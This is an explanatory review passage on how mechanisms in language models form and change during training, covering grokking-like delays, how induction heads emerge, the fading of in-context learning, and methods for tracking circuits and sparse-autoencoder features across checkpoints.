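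Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and had stopped changing. They measured generalisation by briefly training each checkpoint to follow instructions and testing it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They then matched groups of training texts with similar test questions.

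Accuracy on the test questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. Li and colleagues call this "local" grokking because it happens at different times for different parts of the data. They also recorded which experts handled each text. After memorisation, similar texts began to take more similar routes through the model, and the similarity of routes tracked test accuracy closely, with absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

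There are reasons to doubt that this is the same phenomenon. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the step at which the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise at about that step. They also point out that the loss on a text can level off before the model has read it, which is hard to describe as memorisation. The correlations come from at most ten checkpoints and could reflect little more than two quantities that each changed steadily during training. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that the extra instruction training makes it unclear how much of the change came from pretraining, and that the study lacks the held-out examples used in ordinary grokking experiments.

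Muckatira and colleagues tried to make that missing split. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, the researchers searched the training text for the key phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". If either version appeared word for word, they counted the pair as exposed.

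In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80 per cent on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs, depending on the seed and the grammatical rule. This delay appeared for five of the six rules that met the researchers' criteria, but not for the sixth. Dividing the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes did not produce comparable delays. For most of the rules, the gap in probability between the right and wrong sentences widened as accuracy rose, so the improvement doesn't depend only on a pass-or-fail score. Attention from a word to the one it had to agree with also increased, mostly in a few heads.

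This is a better design, but the random split controls only for the size of the groups. Phrases that occur word for word in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model might learn such phrases sooner whether or not it had seen them. The researchers also counted a phrase as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have first seen some pairs only after it had learned to get them right. As Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has never seen "Paula references" has still seen many other singular subjects with singular verbs.

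| | Modular addition | OLMoE | Small language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | Thousands | About one | Less than one |
| Sign that the model has fitted the data | Near-perfect training accuracy | Loss on a training text stops changing | 80% accuracy on exposed phrases |
| Sign that it generalises | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Benchmark accuracy after instruction training | 80% accuracy on unexposed phrases |
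| Internal evidence | Full algorithm | Routes through the experts | Attention in a few heads |

Both studies found a delay between doing well on familiar material and doing well on less familiar material. In modular addition, the sudden improvement happens because a generalising circuit replaces a memorising one, but neither study identified a memorising circuit or showed such a replacement. In 2023, Varma and colleagues gave a reason to expect a less dramatic change in realistic settings. Modular arithmetic has two clearly separated kinds of solution, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. Language draws on many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, so there may be no single moment when one solution replaces another.

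A single skill with a known circuit would allow a closer comparison. One candidate is copying earlier text. Muckatira and colleagues cite Lv and colleagues (2025), who argue that language models learn this skill in a grokking-like way as induction heads form.

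## Induction heads: how a two-step copying circuit forms

Induction heads are useful for studying how mechanisms emerge because researchers know how the circuit works and, in most transformers, can date its appearance to a short period early in training. Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

### The circuit

An attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, at every position in the text. It compares the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions, attends most to the positions whose keys match best, and brings their values to the current position.

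Suppose the text has the form A B … A, where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley". The circuit predicts the second B in two steps:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds a record to B's activations that A came before.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches this record. It attends to B and raises the score of B as the next token.

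The induction head finds B by the token before it, so the circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. The circuit needs two layers because the key at B has to contain information about A, which a head in an earlier layer must move there.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output has to raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, a model can't succeed by recalling common phrases. The definition doesn't specify how the head does this, and in GPT-2 the team saw signs of another method, in which an earlier head attends from the current token to its earlier occurrence and copies that position, and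 the induction head then attends one place further on.

### The transition early in training

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training. The smallest had one layer and no MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning with a simple score, averaged over many texts:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

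If the average loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. This means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window of training, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in the small models trained specially for the study). Induction heads formed in the same window. The total loss also fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never got much better at using context.

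The team also looked at individual tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter book. During the transition, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a repeated name in the passage. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now gave a high probability to another "Dursley" after "Mrs". Many mechanisms could have improved predictions of repeated names, but we would expect copying to cause this mistake as well.

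After the transition, the gap stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same at every model size. Larger models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage over smaller ones in the first ten tokens, before the range where the gap is measured. It is also probably harder to cut another 0.4 from a loss that is already low. In-context learning may therefore still be developing while the gap stays flat.

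### Which evidence is causal

The changes could have coincided for another reason. For example, the models might have learned at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would have allowed induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. The timing is also imprecise for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues saved at most 15 checkpoints of each, doubling the number of steps each time. For the four smaller models in this series, checkpoints came at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window.

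To get stronger evidence, the team changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In a "smeared key" model, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a number α for each head, and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 0.2, the key at B comes 20 per cent from B and 80 per cent from A. A head at the second A can then find B without a previous-token head.

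A one-layer model with smeared keys went through the transition, and a two-layer model with them went through it earlier than an otherwise identical model without them. This makes a coincidence much less likely. But smeared keys help any computation that uses the preceding token, not only induction, and the team tried them only in one- and two-layer models.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning depended on the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Ablating the heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the MLPs may interact with the heads, so it is harder to say how much of the ability comes from the heads. The team had no ablations for the large models.

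The evidence consisted of examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads that met the definition of an induction head also matched more abstract patterns. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning came next in the current one. Another head was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same categories.

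Olsson and colleagues rated how well each kind of evidence supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes happen together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
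| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Analysis of the weights | Weak | None | None |
| Heads that match abstract patterns | None | None | Shows it is plausible |
| Resemblance to small models | None | None | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning as strong and causal, both for small attention-only models and for small models with MLPs.

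### Why the change is sudden

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies the transition in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and the network had to predict that character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could find the answer only in the context. For a while it split its probability between the two labels in the sequence, which made it right half the time. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent.

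The strongest of the eight heads in the second layer reached about 98 per cent accuracy on its own, and the other seven together did about as well without it. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head switched on, the loss still dropped abruptly, though later, whichever head they kept. The suddenness therefore doesn't come from the way the heads' contributions add up.

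They suspected that the parts of a single circuit hold each other back. Their mathematical illustration uses three vectors, but three numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a network has to learn a, b and c so that their product is 1, with the loss

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent increases a at a rate of (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because b and c are small. Each number grows slowly at first, but its growth speeds up the other two, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops. If b and c are fixed at 1, a starts growing at a rate of 0.9, and the loss falls smoothly from the beginning.

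The team used a similar method, which they call clamping, on the real network. At every training step, they replaced the activations of one part of the circuit with the values a perfect version would produce, so the network had to learn only the rest.

| Parts that the team clamped | Parts that the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
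| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits have to develop together. One records the previous token, one matches the query to that record, and one copies the label to the output. Researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy to learn and focused on matching.

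The division also explains some differences in timing. Using more kinds of character or more labels delayed the transition. Clamping showed that extra characters slowed matching but not copying, while extra labels slowed copying but not matching. Measurements of the whole induction head could not have separated these two causes.

Clamping gives the network perfect components that it would never have so early in ordinary training, but the result is still good evidence that the plateau comes from the interaction between the parts, at least in this small network. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the idea that the circuit can form without help from the rest of the network. It uses 19 quantities to describe training on a simple in-context task, and three of them make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the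 loss followed almost the same curve, slightly sooner.

### In-context learning can fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used similar sequences of characters and labels, but each kind of character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore look up the label in the context or store it in its parameters. Every context contained the answer, a condition that earlier research had found encourages in-context learning. To test which method a network was using, the researchers replaced the labels at random with 0 and 1, which made stored labels useless.

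These experiments ran for up to 50 million steps, and accuracy on this test rose and then declined. Earlier experiments in the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Accuracy declined more slowly with wider networks or more kinds of character.

This is roughly grokking in reverse, because stored answers replace a general method. Regularisation helped here too, as a moderate penalty on the squared parameters seemed to prevent the decline for as long as the team trained the networks. This suggests that looking up labels needs smaller parameters than storing them. The team had not tested large language models, and pointed out that language has properties that would delay any decline. They also couldn't explain why in-context learning appeared at all if it would eventually disappear.

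Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) revisited the question in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer network without MLPs. They found that the network came to use a hybrid strategy rather than pure recall. It recalled the stored label but could give it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context.

Suppose character X always has label 24 during training, and character Y always has label 25. The researchers then show the network X with 25 and Y with 24, and ask for X's label. In-context learning gives 25, and the hybrid strategy gives 24. As training went on, the network's answers shifted from the label in the context to the stored one.

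The induction heads in the second layer barely changed during this shift and still attended to a label and copied it to the output. The shift happened in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues replaced every checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training. Checkpoints from after the initial plateau behaved much as they had with their own second layer.

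The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second, and this sharing seems to explain why in-context learning appears. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network got stuck on a long plateau. When the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy, it learned quickly.

That second layer might have been useful only because its network had once used in-context learning. To rule this out, the team trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and took its second layer at different points in training. The layer still helped, but only if they took it after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. They also switched this network to data that allowed both strategies. In-context learning appeared briefly if they switched early, and not at all if the hybrid strategy had fully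 formed.

They summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model:

L = (L_context + μ) × L_hybrid + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

L_context and L_hybrid measure how far each strategy is from being fully learned. The vectors a and d represent the first-layer parts of in-context learning and the hybrid strategy, and the last term penalises having both at once. The two strategies share their remaining parts, and d is larger than a, so d takes longer to learn. If μ is above zero, some loss remains even when in-context learning is perfect, and the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it. If μ is zero, in-context learning develops first and persists.

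The researchers used the model to find a way to make in-context learning last. In the original task, the network had to match two different drawings of the same character, which may have put in-context learning at a disadvantage. When the researchers made the two drawings identical, in-context learning no longer faded. The same change also prevented fading in the 12-layer network from 2023 for as long as they trained it. This is stronger support for the model than its fit to the original curves, because the researchers didn't yet know the outcome when they used the model to choose the experiment.

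### From induction heads to function vectors

"In-context learning" can also mean working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should continue with "small". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that other heads matter more than induction heads for this kind of learning.

These are function-vector heads, whose output contains a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". To find them, the researchers ran the model on prompts with ten examples and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. The more this helped the model give the right answer, the higher the head's score.

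Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Many heads had fairly high scores for both behaviours, so ablating the top induction heads also removed some function-vector heads. When they left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy little more than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially.

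This doesn't refute Olsson and colleagues, who measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Calling both measures "in-context learning" made the results look more contradictory than they were.

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens, and their scores rose sharply. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or after about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. The researchers saw no heads change in the other direction.

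The researchers offer two explanations. Induction may help a head learn a better method, which then replaces it. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads out. But then it is hard to explain why function-vector heads with little induction behaviour are so important. Suppressing induction heads during training would be a better test, which the researchers suggest for future work.

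One of their findings also suggests that induction heads matter more early in training than the end-of-training ablations imply. Accuracy on the tasks began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads formed.

### The circuit's members change

The heads that do the copying may change even while a model keeps its ability to copy. Xu looked for such changes in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models. He counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the token it should copy was at least 50 times a baseline.

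He then compared the first circuit that appeared with the final one, dividing the number of heads in both by the number in either. If each circuit has two heads and they share one, the overlap is one third. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMo, the overlap was low only because the circuit grew, since no early heads dropped out. In Pythia and OLMoE, the circuit gained heads but also lost some early ones. OLMoE's two strongest early heads initially attended to the right token more than 150 times as strongly as the baseline, but at most three times as strongly by the end.

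Some of these heads became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Ablating the three Pythia heads that changed in this way reduced accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points at the early checkpoint but did not reduce it at the end of training, so they had left the circuit by then.

The two strongest early heads in OLMoE instead came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. One of them still mattered at the end of training, since ablating it lowered the test score by 3.1 points. Another head that still mattered had found duplicates all along and had never qualified as an induction head. Finding an earlier copy is part of the method that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, though Xu doesn't show how OLMoE uses it. Still, researchers who identify the circuit only by its attention to the copied token will miss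 some of the heads it depends on. The final models got only 4 to 5 per cent of the test right, so a 3-point drop is large. Random ablations could also change such a low score, so Xu compared each result with several of them.

Attention sinks also formed on a different schedule from induction heads:

| Milestone, in billions of tokens | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
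| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu compares induction with the 50 per cent milestone, which came 11.5 times later in OLMo and 21 times later in OLMoE, and treats them as separate transitions. The evidence is clearest for OLMo, which had no sinks when its induction heads appeared. In OLMoE, the gap is only about twofold at the 10 per cent milestone, although induction may have formed well before the first available checkpoint. The order is unknown in Pythia, which reached both induction and the 10 per cent milestone between the 1.1-billion-token checkpoint and the next one in Xu's sample.

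Xu also found a possible early sign of induction. He measured how many directions a head's outputs spread over when the text varied. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but the head did not pass his test for induction until 6.3 billion. Many other kinds of head also have varied outputs, so the measure can suggest that a head is specialising without showing what it will do. He had only one training run of each model, and different heads might well perform induction with another seed.

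## Following circuits and features from one checkpoint to the next

Each attention head in a transformer is identified by its layer and head number, such as layer 8, head 9. These numbers stay the same throughout training, but the head's parameters change, so it may do one job at step 2,000 and another at step 100,000. To trace a mechanism back from the final model, researchers have to decide what would count as the same mechanism at an earlier checkpoint.

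### The same head, role or algorithm

Suppose that at step 30,000, head 5 of a small language model moves the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet". By step 100,000, head 5 attends mostly to commas, and head 2 moves the information instead. Head 5 is still the same head, because many small updates to its earlier parameters produced its current ones, but its role has passed to head 2. The algorithm hasn't changed, since the model still marks the subject as plural, moves the mark forward and raises the score of plural verbs.

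Whether the mechanism persisted therefore depends on what a researcher follows. To follow a head, she runs the same test on that head at every checkpoint. To follow a role, she tests all the heads at every checkpoint to see which pass, which is how Xu found turnover among induction heads. To follow an algorithm, she has to know its steps and check by intervention that the model still depends on each one.

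Features are harder to follow because nothing in the parameters labels them. The direction that represents "plural", for example, can rotate between checkpoints, so researchers have to find it again at each one.

### Circuits whose members change

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through all 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

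- **Name prediction:** completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Pronouns:** referring to Paul as "he" rather than "she".
- **Greater-than:** completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** choosing "are" after a plural subject.

To find a circuit, the researchers paired each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then used a method called EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how important each connection between two components is. A connection is important if making it carry activations from the corrupted prompt would change the model's answer a lot. They searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all the others carried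 corrupted activations.

They then scored the heads in each circuit for roles that earlier research had identified. Besides induction heads, they looked for successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday"; name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output; and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared. The roles emerged after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Name movers, for instance, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while the models were getting better at predicting names or just before.

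The heads that filled these roles changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head stopped working as one towards the end of training, just as another head started to. Performance on the tasks stayed fairly steady through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm stayed the same through these changes. In the final model, induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, along with duplicate-detecting heads in larger models. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary", while the copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John". For each step, the researchers ablated the heads responsible and measured the effect on the logit difference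 (the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John"). They divided this effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced the same step.

Once the circuit had formed, these ratios were fairly stable and generally above 50 per cent, and those for the final step were above 70 per cent. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function. This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change, but at a ratio of 50 per cent, half of the effect comes from other components, which might have changed. Tigges and colleagues also started measuring only after all the roles had appeared, so their result doesn't show how the model handled names before then. They caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

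The circuit's components changed more than its algorithm did. They changed less in larger models, but the pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Larger models also had larger circuits (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task).

Some of this instability may come from the method. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same tasks with EAP-IG and a second attribution method, and measured overlap as Xu did for induction heads. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, and ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own. So stable circuit membership across checkpoints may only mean that the model keeps relying on the same general-purpose components. These circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs in newer models, so the figures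 may not apply to Pythia. The tests of roles and steps are less vulnerable because they check what the heads do.

### Factual recall in a larger model

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for similar changes in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, using 160 facts such as Canada's capital or the director of *The Godfather*. They examined 40 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 200,000, plus the final model from step 651,581. At each checkpoint, they traced every predicted token back through the network and kept the heads and MLPs whose contributions exceeded a threshold.

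They then gave each component the broadest role it qualified for. A "general" head contributes to about a tenth or more of all the tokens in the test sentences. An "entity" head contributes only to tokens in the subject and the answer. A "relation-answer" head contributes only to answers to one kind of question, such as questions about capitals, and an "answer-specific" head contributes only to the answer for one particular fact.

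| Attention heads, out of 1,024 | Early in training | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

General heads dominated at first, and specialised heads became more common later. The general heads also overlapped the most with those in the final model. Answer-specific heads changed the most, with an overlap of only 0.2 between the last two sampled checkpoints. This does not necessarily mean that they changed quickly, because those checkpoints are about 450,000 steps apart, more than two thirds of the whole run. A head can also count as answer-specific because of a single fact, so small changes in its contribution could move it in or out of the group.

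The MLPs appeared steadier than the attention heads. Most stayed general, although many switched to relation-answer roles around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80 per cent. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this contrast may be partly an artefact. They used a threshold of 0.9 for MLPs and 0.1 for heads, and each MLP contains thousands of neurons that could change roles without the MLP as a whole appearing to change.

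The model also learned locations sooner than people's names. It reached 80 per cent accuracy on location facts by step 25,000 and on names by step 70,000. By about step 65,000, the right name was usually among its ten most probable answers, so the remaining difficulty was ranking it first. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer because the model has more candidates to choose from, as the training text has many more prominent people than prominent places.

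### A circuit that first makes the model worse

All these comparisons use the final mechanism as the standard. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) instead examines a period when name prediction gets worse before it gets better. Three Pythia models start near chance when predicting "Mary" or "John". They then assign a higher probability to "John", the repeated name, before learning to assign a higher probability to "Mary", the correct answer.

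The 160-million-parameter model reached its low point at step 2,000, when it scored "Mary" above "John" on only 31.7 per cent of prompts. It gave both names low probabilities, about 2.4 per cent for "John" and 1.2 per cent for "Mary", and on nearly all prompts its top choice was some other word. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

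Dahiya and Blondin first looked for where in the sentence the trouble arose. They replaced the model's activations at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size. At the low point, this raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.17, so the information at that position was harmful. In the final model that information had become essential, and the same replacement lowered the logit difference from +3.79 to −0.34. Random replacements at three other positions also had large effects, but none of those replacements went from helping to hurting.

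#### The copying heads

To find the heads behind the mistake, the researchers replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement shifted the model's output toward the right name. They selected 21 of the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model, and finalized this set before testing it on prompts with new names and sentence patterns.

In the test, they replaced the output of every selected head at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. Activations from a single other prompt could bring in a competing name and improve the result for the wrong reason, and using an average avoids this. The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model. It also raised it by 0.18 in the separate 160-million-parameter run that Dahiya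 and Blondin had trained to get denser checkpoints.

This shows that the heads did harm, but not that they were copying. To test for copying, the researchers replaced only the information that these heads read at the first "John" with information from a prompt that had another name there. The score of "John" fell by 2.0 and the score of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads were copying the name they read.

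They also built 200 comparison sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention patterns and outputs. In the official 160-million-parameter model, the selected set improved the logit difference by 1.09, while no comparison set improved it by more than 0.06 on the same prompts. In the separate run, the selected set improved it by only 0.319, barely more than the best comparison set's 0.316. A stricter measure, which also requires the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, again gave clear results only for the official models with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

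#### The missing suppressor

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the head that contributes most to the right answer at the end of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, it was head 9 in layer 8, which attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. They tracked the same head back through earlier checkpoints. At the low point, less than 1 per cent of its attention went to the second "John", and it barely affected the name's score. A thousand steps later, as performance recovered, the share was 85 per cent.

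A change that coincides with recovery might contribute little to it, so the researchers copied the head's final parameters into the same head at the low point, leaving the rest of the early model unchanged.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the low point | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
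| Logit difference after the transplant | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Share closed by transplanting eight random heads | −5% | 11% | 6% |

One head out of more than a hundred was enough to make each early model prefer the right name on most prompts, so the early network must already have supplied most of the information that the suppressor needs. Multiplying the early head's original output by 16 raised accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model to only 36.3 per cent, which rules out the simpler explanation that this head was doing the same job too weakly.

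The suppressor explains only part of the recovery. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the final versions of eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 68 to 88 per cent. Ablating the suppressor at the end of training lowered the logit difference considerably in all three models, but the smallest still got 78 per cent of prompts right and the largest 99 per cent.

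#### How far the result extends

Dahiya and Blondin found the dip in accuracy in all nine extra runs they took from PolyPythias, which vary the seed, the data order or the starting parameters. Accuracy at the low point ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 per cent. The dip also persisted with new names, new sentence patterns and names two tokens long. In all nine runs, replacing the second "John" with another name improved the logit difference at the low point. But they did not look for copying heads in these runs, so they showed only that the dip occurs there and depends on repetition.

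In two GPT-2 runs, harmful sensitivity to repetition appeared early and suppression appeared later. The suppressor was head 10 of layer 10 in one run and head 7 of the same layer in the other, so a researcher who checked only the same head in both runs would have concluded that the mechanism had not recurred. A head's effect can also reverse within one run. In the official 160-million-parameter model, the set of copying heads that was harmful at step 2,000 eventually became helpful.

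Other tasks gave mixed results. On a test of factual recall with a competing fact in the prompt, accuracy fell from 57 to 8 per cent before rising to 92, and the attention head that later suppressed the wrong answer had almost no effect during the dip. Subject-verb agreement showed no such dip.

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may be useless until copying has made the repeated name a likely prediction, or the order may come from the training data. They trained small models on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of name-prediction examples. When these made up 5 or 15 per cent of the sequences, accuracy on new names dipped slightly below chance, to about 46 per cent, then recovered to about 90 per cent. The dips appeared with all three seeds. With 30 per cent name-prediction examples, accuracy didn't dip below chance, and with none, the models never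 learned the task. The data can therefore affect whether a dip occurs, but the experiment doesn't show that the same heads cause it.

The detailed account of copying and suppression applies only to the three main Pythia models, all of them small. Their official checkpoints are too far apart to pin down the exact timing, and the researchers don't claim that GPT-2 or OLMo uses the same circuit. But if Tigges and colleagues had started only once the circuit had formed, they could have missed that the early model had working copying heads and almost no suppression, rather than a weak version of the final algorithm.

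### Finding features again at each checkpoint

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is a list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. In the version that Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use, each direction has length 1 and training minimises

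L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to describe each input with few features. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate description.

The simplest approach is to train a separate SAE at every checkpoint. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) does this at six points in the training of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, with 32,768 features in each SAE. Feature 16 in the final SAE responds to text about the smell, colour or state of a substance, but feature 16 in the SAE from step 10,000 is unrelated, because each SAE is trained from scratch and the order of its features is arbitrary. Researchers can compare the kinds of feature they find at each checkpoint, but they can't follow one feature without matching features between SAEs.

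*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) describes one way to match features between neighbouring checkpoints. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best set of pairings, pairs them so that their total similarity is as high as possible. A feature with a partner counts as stable, an old one without a partner has "died", and a new one without a partner has been "born". By linking the pairs across checkpoints, the researchers can calculate what share of the features present at step 1,000 survive to step 143,000.

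Two SAEs can learn different features even from the same activations of the same model. A feature may therefore seem to disappear because the next SAE divided the information differently, while a false match can make two unrelated features look like one lasting feature. Such errors add up over many checkpoints. If each match is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 20 matches is entirely correct only about 36 per cent of the time. Repeating the analysis with SAEs trained from different initial parameters, as the 2026 paper does, is therefore an essential check.

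### Carrying a dictionary forward

Xu and colleagues try to avoid matching features between checkpoints altogether. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then starts each later SAE from the parameters of the previous one. Activations should change only slightly between nearby checkpoints, so feature 16 in one SAE should still be recognisable as feature 16 in the next. Reusing the parameters also saves computation. In one run on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one at most 15 million.

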